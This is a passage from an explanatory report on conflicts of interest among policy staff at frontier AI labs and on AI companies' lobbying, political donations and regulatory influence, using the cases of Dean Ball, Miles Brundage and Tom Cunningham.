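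Finally, people disagree about whether to fear companies or the state more. Aschenbrenner fears a start-up with a superweapon and trusts the president, while Ball trusts neither to hold that much power alone. For now, a government's abuse of its models is harder to undo than a company's, because a company faces courts and police it doesn't control, while no police force has authority over the government. That would change if the police and the courts came to depend on one company's models.

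## Policy analysts inside companies

Some of the people who design rules for frontier AI work for the companies that would have to obey them. Dean Ball wrote his essay on the concentration of power while OpenAI was paying him, and Jack Clark, who helped develop the idea of regulatory markets, is a co-founder of Anthropic. Officials have to decide how far to trust such work, but they can't ignore it, because these writers have seen models and internal debates that outsiders haven't.

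### Lobbying, research and advice

A lobbyist tries to get laws passed, changed or stopped for an employer, and the people they lobby know this. A public policy researcher publishes claims about the world, such as how many jobs AI will replace, and readers expect those claims to be accurate whether or not they help the company. An adviser on internal governance tells executives and directors what the company should do, such as whether to use an unreleased model to help develop its successor, and most of this advice never becomes public.

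| Job | Audience | What the work should serve | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Legislators and officials | The employer's lawful interests | Misleading officials |
| Public policy research | Officials, academics and the public | An accurate account of the facts | Softening or omitting findings that hurt the employer |
| Internal governance advice | Executives and the board | The company's stated mission, including safety | Telling executives what they want to hear |

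One person can do more than one of these jobs. *That Untravell'd World*, Ball's newsletter post announcing his move to OpenAI, describes the team he would lead, Strategic Futures. The team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works on legislative proposals and OpenAI's internal governance. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that the team would not be the traditional lobbying group, which is Chris Lehane's Global Affairs, but his post lists Global Affairs policy staff among the people the team works with.

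OpenAI's economists were closer to the lobbyists. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, relaying a WIRED investigation from December 2025, reported that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, answered to Lehane. That means the person judging the chief economist's work was also responsible for the company's political position, though it doesn't prove that Lehane ever changed a paper.

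### What counts as a conflict of interest

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In 2009 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's welfare, and a researcher's is sound research. Secondary interests, most of which are legitimate, include money, promotion, fame and loyalty to friends.

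Because a conflict of interest is defined by risk, a person can have one and still act entirely fairly. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its trial even if nobody has shown that the judge would rule unfairly. Pointing out a conflict also doesn't refute an argument. Who pays Ball doesn't affect whether his claim that rulers will need fewer soldiers and taxpayers is true.

The committee judged how serious a conflict is by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is close and the person has a lot of discretion. An employee who writes about frontier AI policy has a close relationship with the company and a lot of discretion, because so much of the subject is a matter of judgement. The harm could be large, and outsiders often can't check the work because they don't have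 the company's data.

It isn't always clear which policies would benefit a lab. It might want weaker rules, or strict ones that hurt its smaller competitors more. An analyst who calls for regulation is therefore not necessarily arguing against the employer's interest.

### Why shares may matter less than the job

Suppose an analyst owns $2 million of shares in her employer, and a proposed law would cut their value by 5%, or $100,000. She is writing a paper that would raise the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. In expectation, publishing it costs her

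$2,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = $1,000.

Someone with $2 million in shares can afford to lose $1,000 by publishing what she believes, and that figure generously assumes that her paper changes the law's chances of passing by one percentage point. An executive with $200 million in shares, whose opposition could lower those chances by five points, has $500,000 at stake. Shares therefore create a more serious conflict of interest for the people who approve papers than for most of the people who write them.

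Dina (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that OpenAI hired Ball before its planned stock market flotation. A flotation could make the share price more sensitive to political news, but even if the law cut the price by 10% instead of 5%, the analyst's expected loss would be only $2,000.

Now suppose the same paper raises the chance that she loses her job by two percentage points, and that over the next three years the job would have paid her $900,000 more than her best alternative. The expected cost to her is then $18,000. These numbers are invented, but the comparison would usually have the same result, because one analyst has very little effect on national law and a considerable effect on her boss's opinion of her.

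She also has to think about whether the paper will come out. If there is a 30% chance that reviewers will block a critical paper after six months' work, she loses nearly two months of work on average by choosing that subject. She might pick a safer one without anybody telling her to.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to disparage the company, and threatened in the paperwork that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. After Vox exposed the practice, OpenAI dropped it, and Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. For someone with $2 million in shares, even a 1% chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $20,000, 20 times the paper's effect through the law.

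All of this assumes that people calculate what they stand to gain, and they may not. In 2016 Colette DeJong and colleagues compared the prescriptions of nearly 280,000 American doctors with records of meals that drug companies had bought them. Doctors who accepted a single meal, worth less than $20 on average, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who accepted none. Some of them may have accepted the meal because they already liked the drug, so the comparison can't show that the meal changed anyone's mind, but it is a reason not to assume that small sums are harmless.

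### How an employer can shape the analysis

Hiring can favor analysts who already agree with a company. Ball wrote that he took his job at OpenAI because he had talked with its leaders for years and thought they shared many of his objectives, so he didn't expect to disagree starkly with them. His views may be completely sincere, but the public still gets an unrepresentative sample of opinion, because the analysts who disagree most with a lab are unlikely to apply or to get an offer.

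After a company hires policy analysts, it influences what they study. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage complained that he had no time for several research topics he considered important. Outsiders can rarely detect this influence because they don't notice when a study is never started.

Managers also decide what analysts may see. An economist with access to chat logs can measure how people use a model today, but she would need the company's internal forecasts to write about how its next model will affect their jobs. If she sees the forecasts, confidentiality rules may stop her from citing them, even to correct the company's public statements.

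Then someone has to approve publication. Lawyers, security staff and the communications department may each object, sometimes with good reason, since a paper might reveal a trade secret or a jailbreak that still works. Brundage helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and still thinks companies may reasonably set some limits on what their staff publish. But a reviewer can call a paper dangerous when it is merely embarrassing, and readers will never hear about the disagreement.

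A paper can still change between approval and publication. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had begun an extra review of papers on "sensitive topics", and that a senior manager had told the researchers on one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Researchers can do that without changing any numbers, but a more positive title and summary may still affect what officials conclude, since many of them read nothing else.

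Finally, readers can't see what staff decide not to write. If an analyst publishes nothing critical of her employer for a year, readers can't tell whether she found nothing to criticise or decided that publishing criticism wasn't worth the trouble.

### Going inside or staying out

Ball joined a lab mainly because labs now make some of the most important decisions about AI, including decisions about internal use that laws triggered by a model's release don't cover. Someone inside can object before the company decides. He said his ideas about governing labs would remain hopelessly abstract as long as he stayed outside, though he added that he was speaking only about his own career and that other people could do good AI policy work elsewhere.

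Brundage's time at OpenAI is good evidence that insiders can change what a company does. His teams started its external red-teaming programme and led the work on its first several system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. An outsider could probably only have recommended these things.

However, the company can take that influence away. An adviser who recommends a delay can't make the executives accept it, and if they refuse, confidentiality may prevent him from telling anyone. He can resign in protest. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have quit the Trump administration over its supply-chain designation of Anthropic if he had still worked there. But a threat to resign is useful only while the employer wants to keep the adviser, and he can carry it out only once.

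People who stay outside the companies can publish what they like, and readers are more inclined to believe them. Brundage thought officials needed to act faster, and noticed that they often dismissed such warnings from industry as hype. He also wanted to work on industry-wide problems. An OpenAI employee comparing safety practices at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would struggle to get confidential information from the other two companies, or to convince anyone that the comparison was fair.

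Independence is also hard to keep outside a company, because outside researchers need money and access too. When Brundage was planning his non-profit, OpenAI offered it funding, early access to models and free use of its systems, and promised not to review his papers before publication. He hadn't decided whether to accept when he left, because the help might compromise his independence or appear to. A researcher who relies on a lab for early access has some of the same conflict of interest as an employee, since a harsh paper might end the arrangement.

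Outsiders also learn things late. Brundage wrote that academics studying how governments could control computing power generally lagged well behind the industry. People in the labs already knew that a model could do better if it used more computing power while answering, but academics had only begun to consider what this meant for policy.

In 2024 he was willing to give up some access because he thought there wasn't a large gap between what labs had and what the public could use. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI has built GPT-6.1 Astra and decided not to release it. *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (Berruezo, 2026) quotes Ball as saying that OpenAI should be transparent about what it is seeing "that governments are definitely not seeing". If Ball is right about what governments can see, it matters more than it did in 2024 that companies have honest people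 inside them and that those people are free to speak.

Brundage said that policy research is more often better done outside companies than safety and security work is, although a company still needs some people inside who push for good policies. That seems right, because nobody can advise on an unreleased model without knowing about it. Someone who studies whether the law should require audits gains much less from being inside and loses more credibility.

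### Miles Brundage's departure, 2024

Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He joined the policy team as a researcher, later ran the company's policy research, and ended as senior adviser for AGI readiness. In that role, he advised executives and the board on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.

He gave several related reasons, which he said were hard to rank. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could no longer publish on everything he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased, because he was sure he hadn't been entirely impartial despite trying. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. And he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what he thought they needed to do.

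He concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI then disbanded his AGI Readiness team and moved its members to other teams. Fortune (2024) described his departure as one of many and reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August of that year. Fortune's sources said OpenAI had allowed just nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before launch.

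Brundage's own account is much more favorable to OpenAI. He called the role essentially his dream job and encouraged most people who could work at OpenAI to do so. He was still an employee when he published his post, so it is itself in-house writing, and he thanked Kwon and Altman, the chief executive, among many others, for comments on earlier versions. OpenAI did let him, a senior adviser, say publicly that the company wasn't ready.

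His testimony is strong evidence that OpenAI's review process had become a burden, even to someone who had helped design it. But he didn't name any paper that the company had blocked, so his testimony isn't evidence that it suppressed a particular finding. He has since founded a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier labs.

### Tom Cunningham's departure, 2025

The complaint from OpenAI's economists was more serious, but the evidence for it is less direct. Tom Cunningham, who worked on the economic research team, left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, as reported in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message to colleagues that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left in recent months.

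Other people told WIRED anonymously that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on AI's possible economic harms, such as job losses, and preferred positive results. One positive result was a report that AI saved its users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji in 2024, and that the team's rigorous analysis covered disruption as well as benefits. That could be true without answering the complaint, because a team can publish more overall while avoiding one subject.

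In a reply to staff that WIRED saw, Kwon wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but that it puts AI into the world as well as studying it, so "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that the company will act on the problems its researchers find, or that it should hold back a bad finding until it has a solution to announce. An economist who wanted to publish promptly would have objected to the second.

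Cunningham now works at METR, the non-profit that has investigated incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, while at OpenAI he co-authored research on how people use ChatGPT, so the company did publish some of the team's work. Settling the dispute would require a list of the studies that economists proposed and OpenAI dropped or delayed, with the reasons, but no such list is public.

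### Dean Ball's arrival, 2026

Ball started at OpenAI on 6 July 2026. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* quotes his new boss, Kwon, as saying, "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing."

Ball said that independence was his key condition for taking the job. He said nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book, and he could publicly disagree with the company and its leaders. He made exceptions for lawsuits involving OpenAI, future products and other confidential plans. He also said he would have to find a suitable tone for his new role, though OpenAI would not choose it for him. He remained a nonresident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

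These terms are generous compared with the review that wore Brundage down, and the exceptions are ordinary for any employee. But the exceptions cover some of what the public would most like to know. Ball's team works on catastrophic risk and recursive self-improvement, and a company plan to let a new model help train its successor would be confidential. He could write freely about whether labs should do this, but he couldn't mention that his own lab was about to.

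The promise also concerns what happens before publication. Ball's announcement doesn't mention any protection against losing his job or being left out of meetings because of something he has published.

In August his team launched a blog on OpenAI's website. In *These Parchment Barriers*, the version of the launch essay he sent to his newsletter readers, Ball said that it reflected only his views and that the same would be true of all future posts on the blog. Ball (2026) repeats the notice for himself in *The Silent Consensus*, published on the blog in November. Such a notice identifies whose opinions a post expresses, but not whether anyone else edited it. It's unclear whether OpenAI reviews the blog's posts, because Ball's June promise named his newsletter, X account and book, and the blog didn't exist yet.

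He lost some credibility as soon as he joined. Thirty days after he started, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks moves between government and business, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

### The dispute over Chinese models

Less than two weeks into the job, Ball found that posting from a personal account did little to separate his views from his employer's. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just unveiled Kimi K3, a powerful model whose weights it planned to publish so that anyone could run or modify it. On X, Ball praised the model as roughly level with American labs' models from early 2026. But he called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI progress, because companies will invest less in data centres if similar models are free. Scientific American quotes his fear that a world dominated by such models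 could end in "full AI communism", which he described as "a dystopian hellscape".

Dean Ball caused most of the trouble with his remark, reported in Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026), that the Trump administration would eventually decide its best strategy was to create regulatory risk around using Chinese models. Officials wouldn't need a ban, because banks and other regulated firms would avoid anything that might get them into trouble.

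David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, asked whether Ball was advocating regulatory capture that would benefit his new employer. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball had said that several agencies, including the Pentagon, had already sent companies a message by blocking Chinese AI for their own employees, and Michael replied that the agencies had done so through a democratic process and not "some Deep State scheme".

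Ball then clarified that he had not meant "ill-justified soft-law discouragement of Chinese AI" was a good idea. Some reporting supports reading his remark as a forecast. The AI Daily Brief's *The Fight Over Which AI Models You Can Use* (2026) relays an Axios report about a secret effort within the administration to curb Chinese AI, in which one source said that enough regulatory doubt would achieve this without a ban. Officials were reportedly already considering what Ball described. Still, he had called it their "best strategy", which a reader could reasonably take as praise.

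OpenAI stood to gain if American businesses became afraid of free Chinese models, whether Ball was forecasting or recommending. So Sacks was right to raise the conflict, but he couldn't infer from it that Ball was trying to help OpenAI. Ball's earlier statements only partly clarify his motives. He had told The Cognitive Revolution that he was a "spiritual supporter of open source" who found its economics and national security problems "pretty rough", which is similar to what he wrote in July. But he had already accepted the OpenAI job when he said it. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also describes him as personally supportive of open models, and notes that he works at OpenAI and that many prominent voices on AI have an incentive to play down the best open ones.

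The press soon attributed the opinion of OpenAI's head of strategic futures to the company. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) used a remark by "one OpenAI executive" about a dystopian hellscape to illustrate what OpenAI and Anthropic thought of their cheaper Chinese competitors. Five days later, Forlini's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) listed OpenAI among those companies. Forlini asked whether OpenAI's public position was sincere. If it was, its head of strategic futures had been more hostile to Chinese models than the company was.

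The episode suggests OpenAI keeps its promise. Ball's post had annoyed two influential people in Trump's circle, and Axios thought this might bring more scrutiny of the company. An employer that approved his posts in advance would probably have blocked it. He kept his job, and OpenAI gave his team its own blog the following month.

### The call to end the "race"

In September Ball publicly opposed the idea of an AI race, which the president he once worked for still promotes. He had been the main staff author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race". He told Berruezo that if he could change one thing about the plan, it would be the title, and that he had written the same thing after leaving the White House.

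In the same answer, he declined as an OpenAI employee to say what American policy towards China should be, because that was for elected leaders and not private corporations to decide. "Speaking as a private citizen", he said that an arms race "benefits nobody". He separated the two roles carefully, but the interview's headline identified him as "Dean Ball (OpenAI)".

A few days later he wrote on social media that it was time to end the era of the race. According to Exame's summary of his reasoning, experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to guarantee, that frontier systems won't do dangerous and unpredictable things, so competing to build them first would be madness. He wanted countries to coordinate, and governments to work as partners on alignment, security and monitoring. He had suggested to Berruezo that developers might slow the growth of AI's intelligence for 6 to 12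 months while they worked on making models easier to monitor.

Ball may well have reached this conclusion by himself, but publishing it doesn't prove his independence. He took little risk, because his bosses, including Altman, were saying similar things at about the same time. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Leading labs might also profit from a slowdown that bound their competitors, even though a company that sells frontier models might be expected to favor racing.

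In October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard attacking what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably take over running society. He said he despised it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). OpenAI published a version of the lecture on its website. An employee can criticise a whole industry fairly safely, because no particular manager has to defend himself. Opposing a specific decision that was earning OpenAI money would be a harder test of Ball's independence.

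### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In March 2026 Anthropic combined its researchers who study AI's effects on society and the economy with the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, in a new Anthropic Institute led by Clark. As a co-founder, Clark can protect researchers from other executives better than a middle manager can, but he also owns far more of the company than the researchers do.

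Since 2025 Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies millions of conversations with Claude by the kind of work people are doing. It also releases data behind the results, so outside economists can look for patterns that Anthropic didn't mention. But they can't read the conversations, and they depend on how Anthropic sorts them.

Amodei has been much more willing than OpenAI to talk about job losses, and eWeek contrasts his repeated warnings about white-collar work with OpenAI's reported caution. But frankness about harm isn't proof of independence. Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear as part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Whether or not he is right, warning of harm can also be good for business, for instance by making a company's product sound extraordinarily powerful.

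Google DeepMind has published policy research with outsiders. In 2023 its researcher Lewis Ho and several co-authors described possible international institutions for advanced AI. The co-authors included academics such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as Miles Brundage, who was then at OpenAI. Outside co-authors can object if a company tries to weaken a paper, because their own reputations are at stake.

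DeepMind's publication rules have become stricter. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish studies that might help competitors or make its Gemini models compare badly with others, and that it held back some "strategic" generative AI papers for six months. Policy staff elsewhere at Google already had reason to be careful. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

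DeepMind's staff have a somewhat different financial interest from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its money from advertising, so a law restricting frontier models would probably affect the value of its shares less than that of the other two companies' shares. Google still hasn't been more relaxed about publication, which fits the earlier calculation that employees' jobs mattered more than their shares.

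### Sponsorship and results in other fields

Nobody has measured how much employment at a lab affects policy research on AI. The best evidence on how industry money affects research comes from medicine, where many teams study the same question and reviewers can compare teams that have industry funding with teams that don't.

In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed such comparisons for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. The reviewers suspected that the bias came from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug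 with a weak alternative.

Companies can also leave results unpublished. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues looked up 74 antidepressant trials that manufacturers had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only three were published as failures. A doctor who read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the true figure was 51%. Turner's team could discover this only because the agency had its own record of every trial, and no such record exists for policy research at AI labs.

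Review articles, in which authors interpret other people's studies, are more like policy writing than drug trials are. The effects there can be much larger:

| Reviewers | What they examined | Authors or reviews with industry ties | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Bero (1998) | 106 review articles on passive smoking | 94% concluded it was not harmful | 13% |
| Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) | 18 conclusions on sugary drinks and weight gain | 83% found too little evidence of a link | 17% |

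None of these figures carries over directly to AI. The sugary drinks comparison included only six conclusions with industry ties. Tobacco companies recruited scientists to dispute evidence that smoke was harmful, whereas many people at the labs joined because they were worried about AI. In medicine, reviewers can eventually tell who was wrong, but people may never agree on whether a licensing law would have prevented a catastrophe. But the comparison may understate the conflict of interest at the labs, because most sponsored medical researchers work for a university or hospital and would still have a job if the sponsor left.

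Readers can still estimate how much weight to give a company's research. Suppose a policy the company likes has a 50% chance of being safe. An independent study would have a favourable result 80% of the time if the policy is safe and 20% of the time if it is unsafe, so a reader who sees a favourable result should be 80% confident that the policy is safe. The company's own study might have a favourable result 90% of the time if the policy is safe and 50% of the time if it is unsafe. A favourable result should then raise the reader's confidence from 50% to only 64%.

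With the same numbers, a reader should be 83% confident that the policy is unsafe after an unfavourable result from the company, compared with 80% after an unfavourable independent study. Research deserves a little extra weight when it actually hurts the company paying for it. Brundage's statement that OpenAI was not ready for AGI probably counts as harmful to the company, whereas a warning that its next model will be frighteningly powerful might not.

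## Lobbying, political money and moves between jobs

Besides publishing research, AI companies pay lobbyists, fund election campaigns and hire people who used to write the rules. Most of this is legal and some of it helps officials, so judging when it harms the public requires care.

### When influence becomes capture

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition of regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Taken literally, this includes a company correcting a technical error in a bill. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, counts a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this narrower test, a good law isn't capture even if a company lobbied for it.

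The first condition is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

In George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies ask for strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. Critics who call AI safety rules a barrier to competition usually have this in mind. But companies can also capture policy by getting weak rules, or none. So two people who complain of capture may want opposite things, and it helps to ask which rule they mean and who gained from it.

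*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI labs can influence a regulator without bribing anyone. Officials who hear mostly from the labs, and know less than they do, can sincerely come to see the subject as the labs do. The paper adds that a regulator would also come under pressure from lawyers, media companies, universities and others whose income AI threatens.

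Officials are more likely to be misled when they can't check the expertise they are given, or don't realise that it is advocacy. When an engineer says that a test can't measure what a bill assumes it does, a committee can ask another engineer. It also knows who pays a lobbyist who wants a higher threshold.

### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 anonymous interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people from American civil society and four from think tanks in the EU and Britain. One interview was with a group, so there were slightly more than 17 people. They did not approach anyone who worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered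 most in AI policy.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or computing power that shapes research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
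| Media capture | Sponsored content and jointly run events | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 |

Companies can set the agenda without lying. The former congressional staffer said companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", and compared it to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Other experts gave the example of the companies' voluntary safety policies, which could become the starting point for regulation. They were right, since three states now require large developers to publish such policies. This doesn't mean the laws are bad, and Wei and colleagues say that self-regulation is often beneficial.

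Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. A majority worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules, and only three discussed companies using rules against their competitors.

These counts show how many experts mentioned a channel, not how much it changed any law. The sample wasn't random, the table may have prompted some answers, and the people who knew most about what companies were asking for worked at the companies. To show capture, a researcher would need to trace a change in a law to a company's request and show that the change hurt the public. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law, a much darker view than most of these experts took.

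The ranking is also out of date. Donations came up in only four interviews, but 18 months later a political group launched with more than $100 million to spend on AI. OpenAI has bought a daily technology talk show, TBPN, and put it under its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government have to report their spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, both company records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) puts their first-half totals at $3.53 million and $2.22 million. Over the nine months, Anthropic, which asks for stricter rules, spent $5.64 million, about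 50% more than the $3.75 million spent by OpenAI, its larger rival.

Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) reports that Meta spent $5.1 million in one quarter of 2023 and Anthropic spent at least $50,000. Google and Meta also lobby about privacy, advertising and children's safety, so their totals are a poor measure of their lobbying on AI.

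*Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, reports that Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic hired 234 lobbyists for AI policy in six months. That is one lobbyist for every 2.3 members of Congress, though the article incorrectly gives the ratio as one for every 1.5.

A filing lists subjects but usually not which side the company took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. For example, OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists antitrust protection for companies that share information, but Lehane has said that the labs need no waiver to talk to each other about safety. The filing doesn't show whether OpenAI wanted written confirmation of something it already considered legal or broader protection than Lehane's statement suggested.

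Lobbyists also ask for government support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the companies were making the case for "an affirmative government industrial policy" as much as they were deterring regulation.

### Super PACs in the midterms

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, provided it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The largest one on the AI industry's side is Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one affiliate supports Democrats, another supports Republicans, and a non-profit arm, Build American AI, runs advertisements about issues and doesn't have to name its donors.

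On the other side, Public First supports candidates who want stricter oversight. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported the donations below, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reported the results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight, and no federal law that overrides the states |
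| Main donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, $50 million; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, at least $40 million |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided at the time | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, which cites WIRED. The group and a closely linked committee spent $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count, to help Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

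The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, said in an article in The Nation that the founders of Leading the Future wanted to "make an example" of him. The group spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

The general election is a poor test of the money's influence. HR NEWS cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. Voters had turned against data centres, and open support from the industry could hurt a candidate. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against each of two candidates who lost, but Democrats did well everywhere that night, so the spending may not have caused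 the losses.

A super PAC can succeed even if its candidates lose. For example, what happened to Bores might deter a state legislator from sponsoring an AI bill, and no election result would show it. Opponents of regulation also have an easier job than supporters, because a bill has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto, and opponents need to stop it at only one of those stages. But the politicians they help don't always do what they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he still came out in favour of state AI regulation.

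AI money was also a small part of the total spent on the election. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, and the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord for the company, promising outside audits of AI while his donation to Leading the Future supported candidates who opposed AI restrictions. OpenAI says the donation was personal. In an earlier post quoted by Reuters, Brockman wrote that "being pro-AI does not mean being anti-regulation". That is true, but Leading the Future was then spending millions on candidates such as Andy Barr, who wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

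Accounts differ on how far OpenAI itself was involved. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that Lehane advised on setting up the group and, according to people in AI policy, picked one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that he picked the leader when asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in a text message that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". OpenAI and Leading the Future both say the company has given nothing. Leamer was in a position to know, but he may have been treating Brockman and OpenAI as the same donor. Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is one of them.

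OpenAI's employees had more effect than its critics. They questioned Lehane about the group at a tense meeting in May, and on 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from the group. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

### From SB 1047 to the "AI election"

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required large developers to assess catastrophic risks and be able to shut their models down, and would have made them liable for harm. The Revolving Door Project found that OpenAI paid a lobbying firm $107,750 that year to work on AI legislation, including this bill. OpenAI argued publicly that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. The governor vetoed the bill.

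Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute says in Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro* (2026) that OpenAI's 2025 agenda concentrated on faster development, fewer regulatory obstacles and more infrastructure. In spring 2026 the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. After employees complained, it withdrew its support and endorsed SB 315, the Illinois law that requires independent audits. It then suggested that the laws in Illinois, New York and California could be the model for a federal law.

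On 4 November, the day after the midterms, Lehane (2026) published *Special Edition*, which sets out five questions for presidential candidates in 2028, on safety, the economy, children, affordability and competition with China. DCNews' *Nota secretă OpenAI către pretendenții la președinția SUA*, citing Politico, reports that the essay had first gone privately to about six possible candidates. According to Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, Lehane calls for enforceable safety standards, independent assessments, public oversight and a way to restrict or shut down dangerous systems. SB 1047 also provided for risk assessments and shutdowns.

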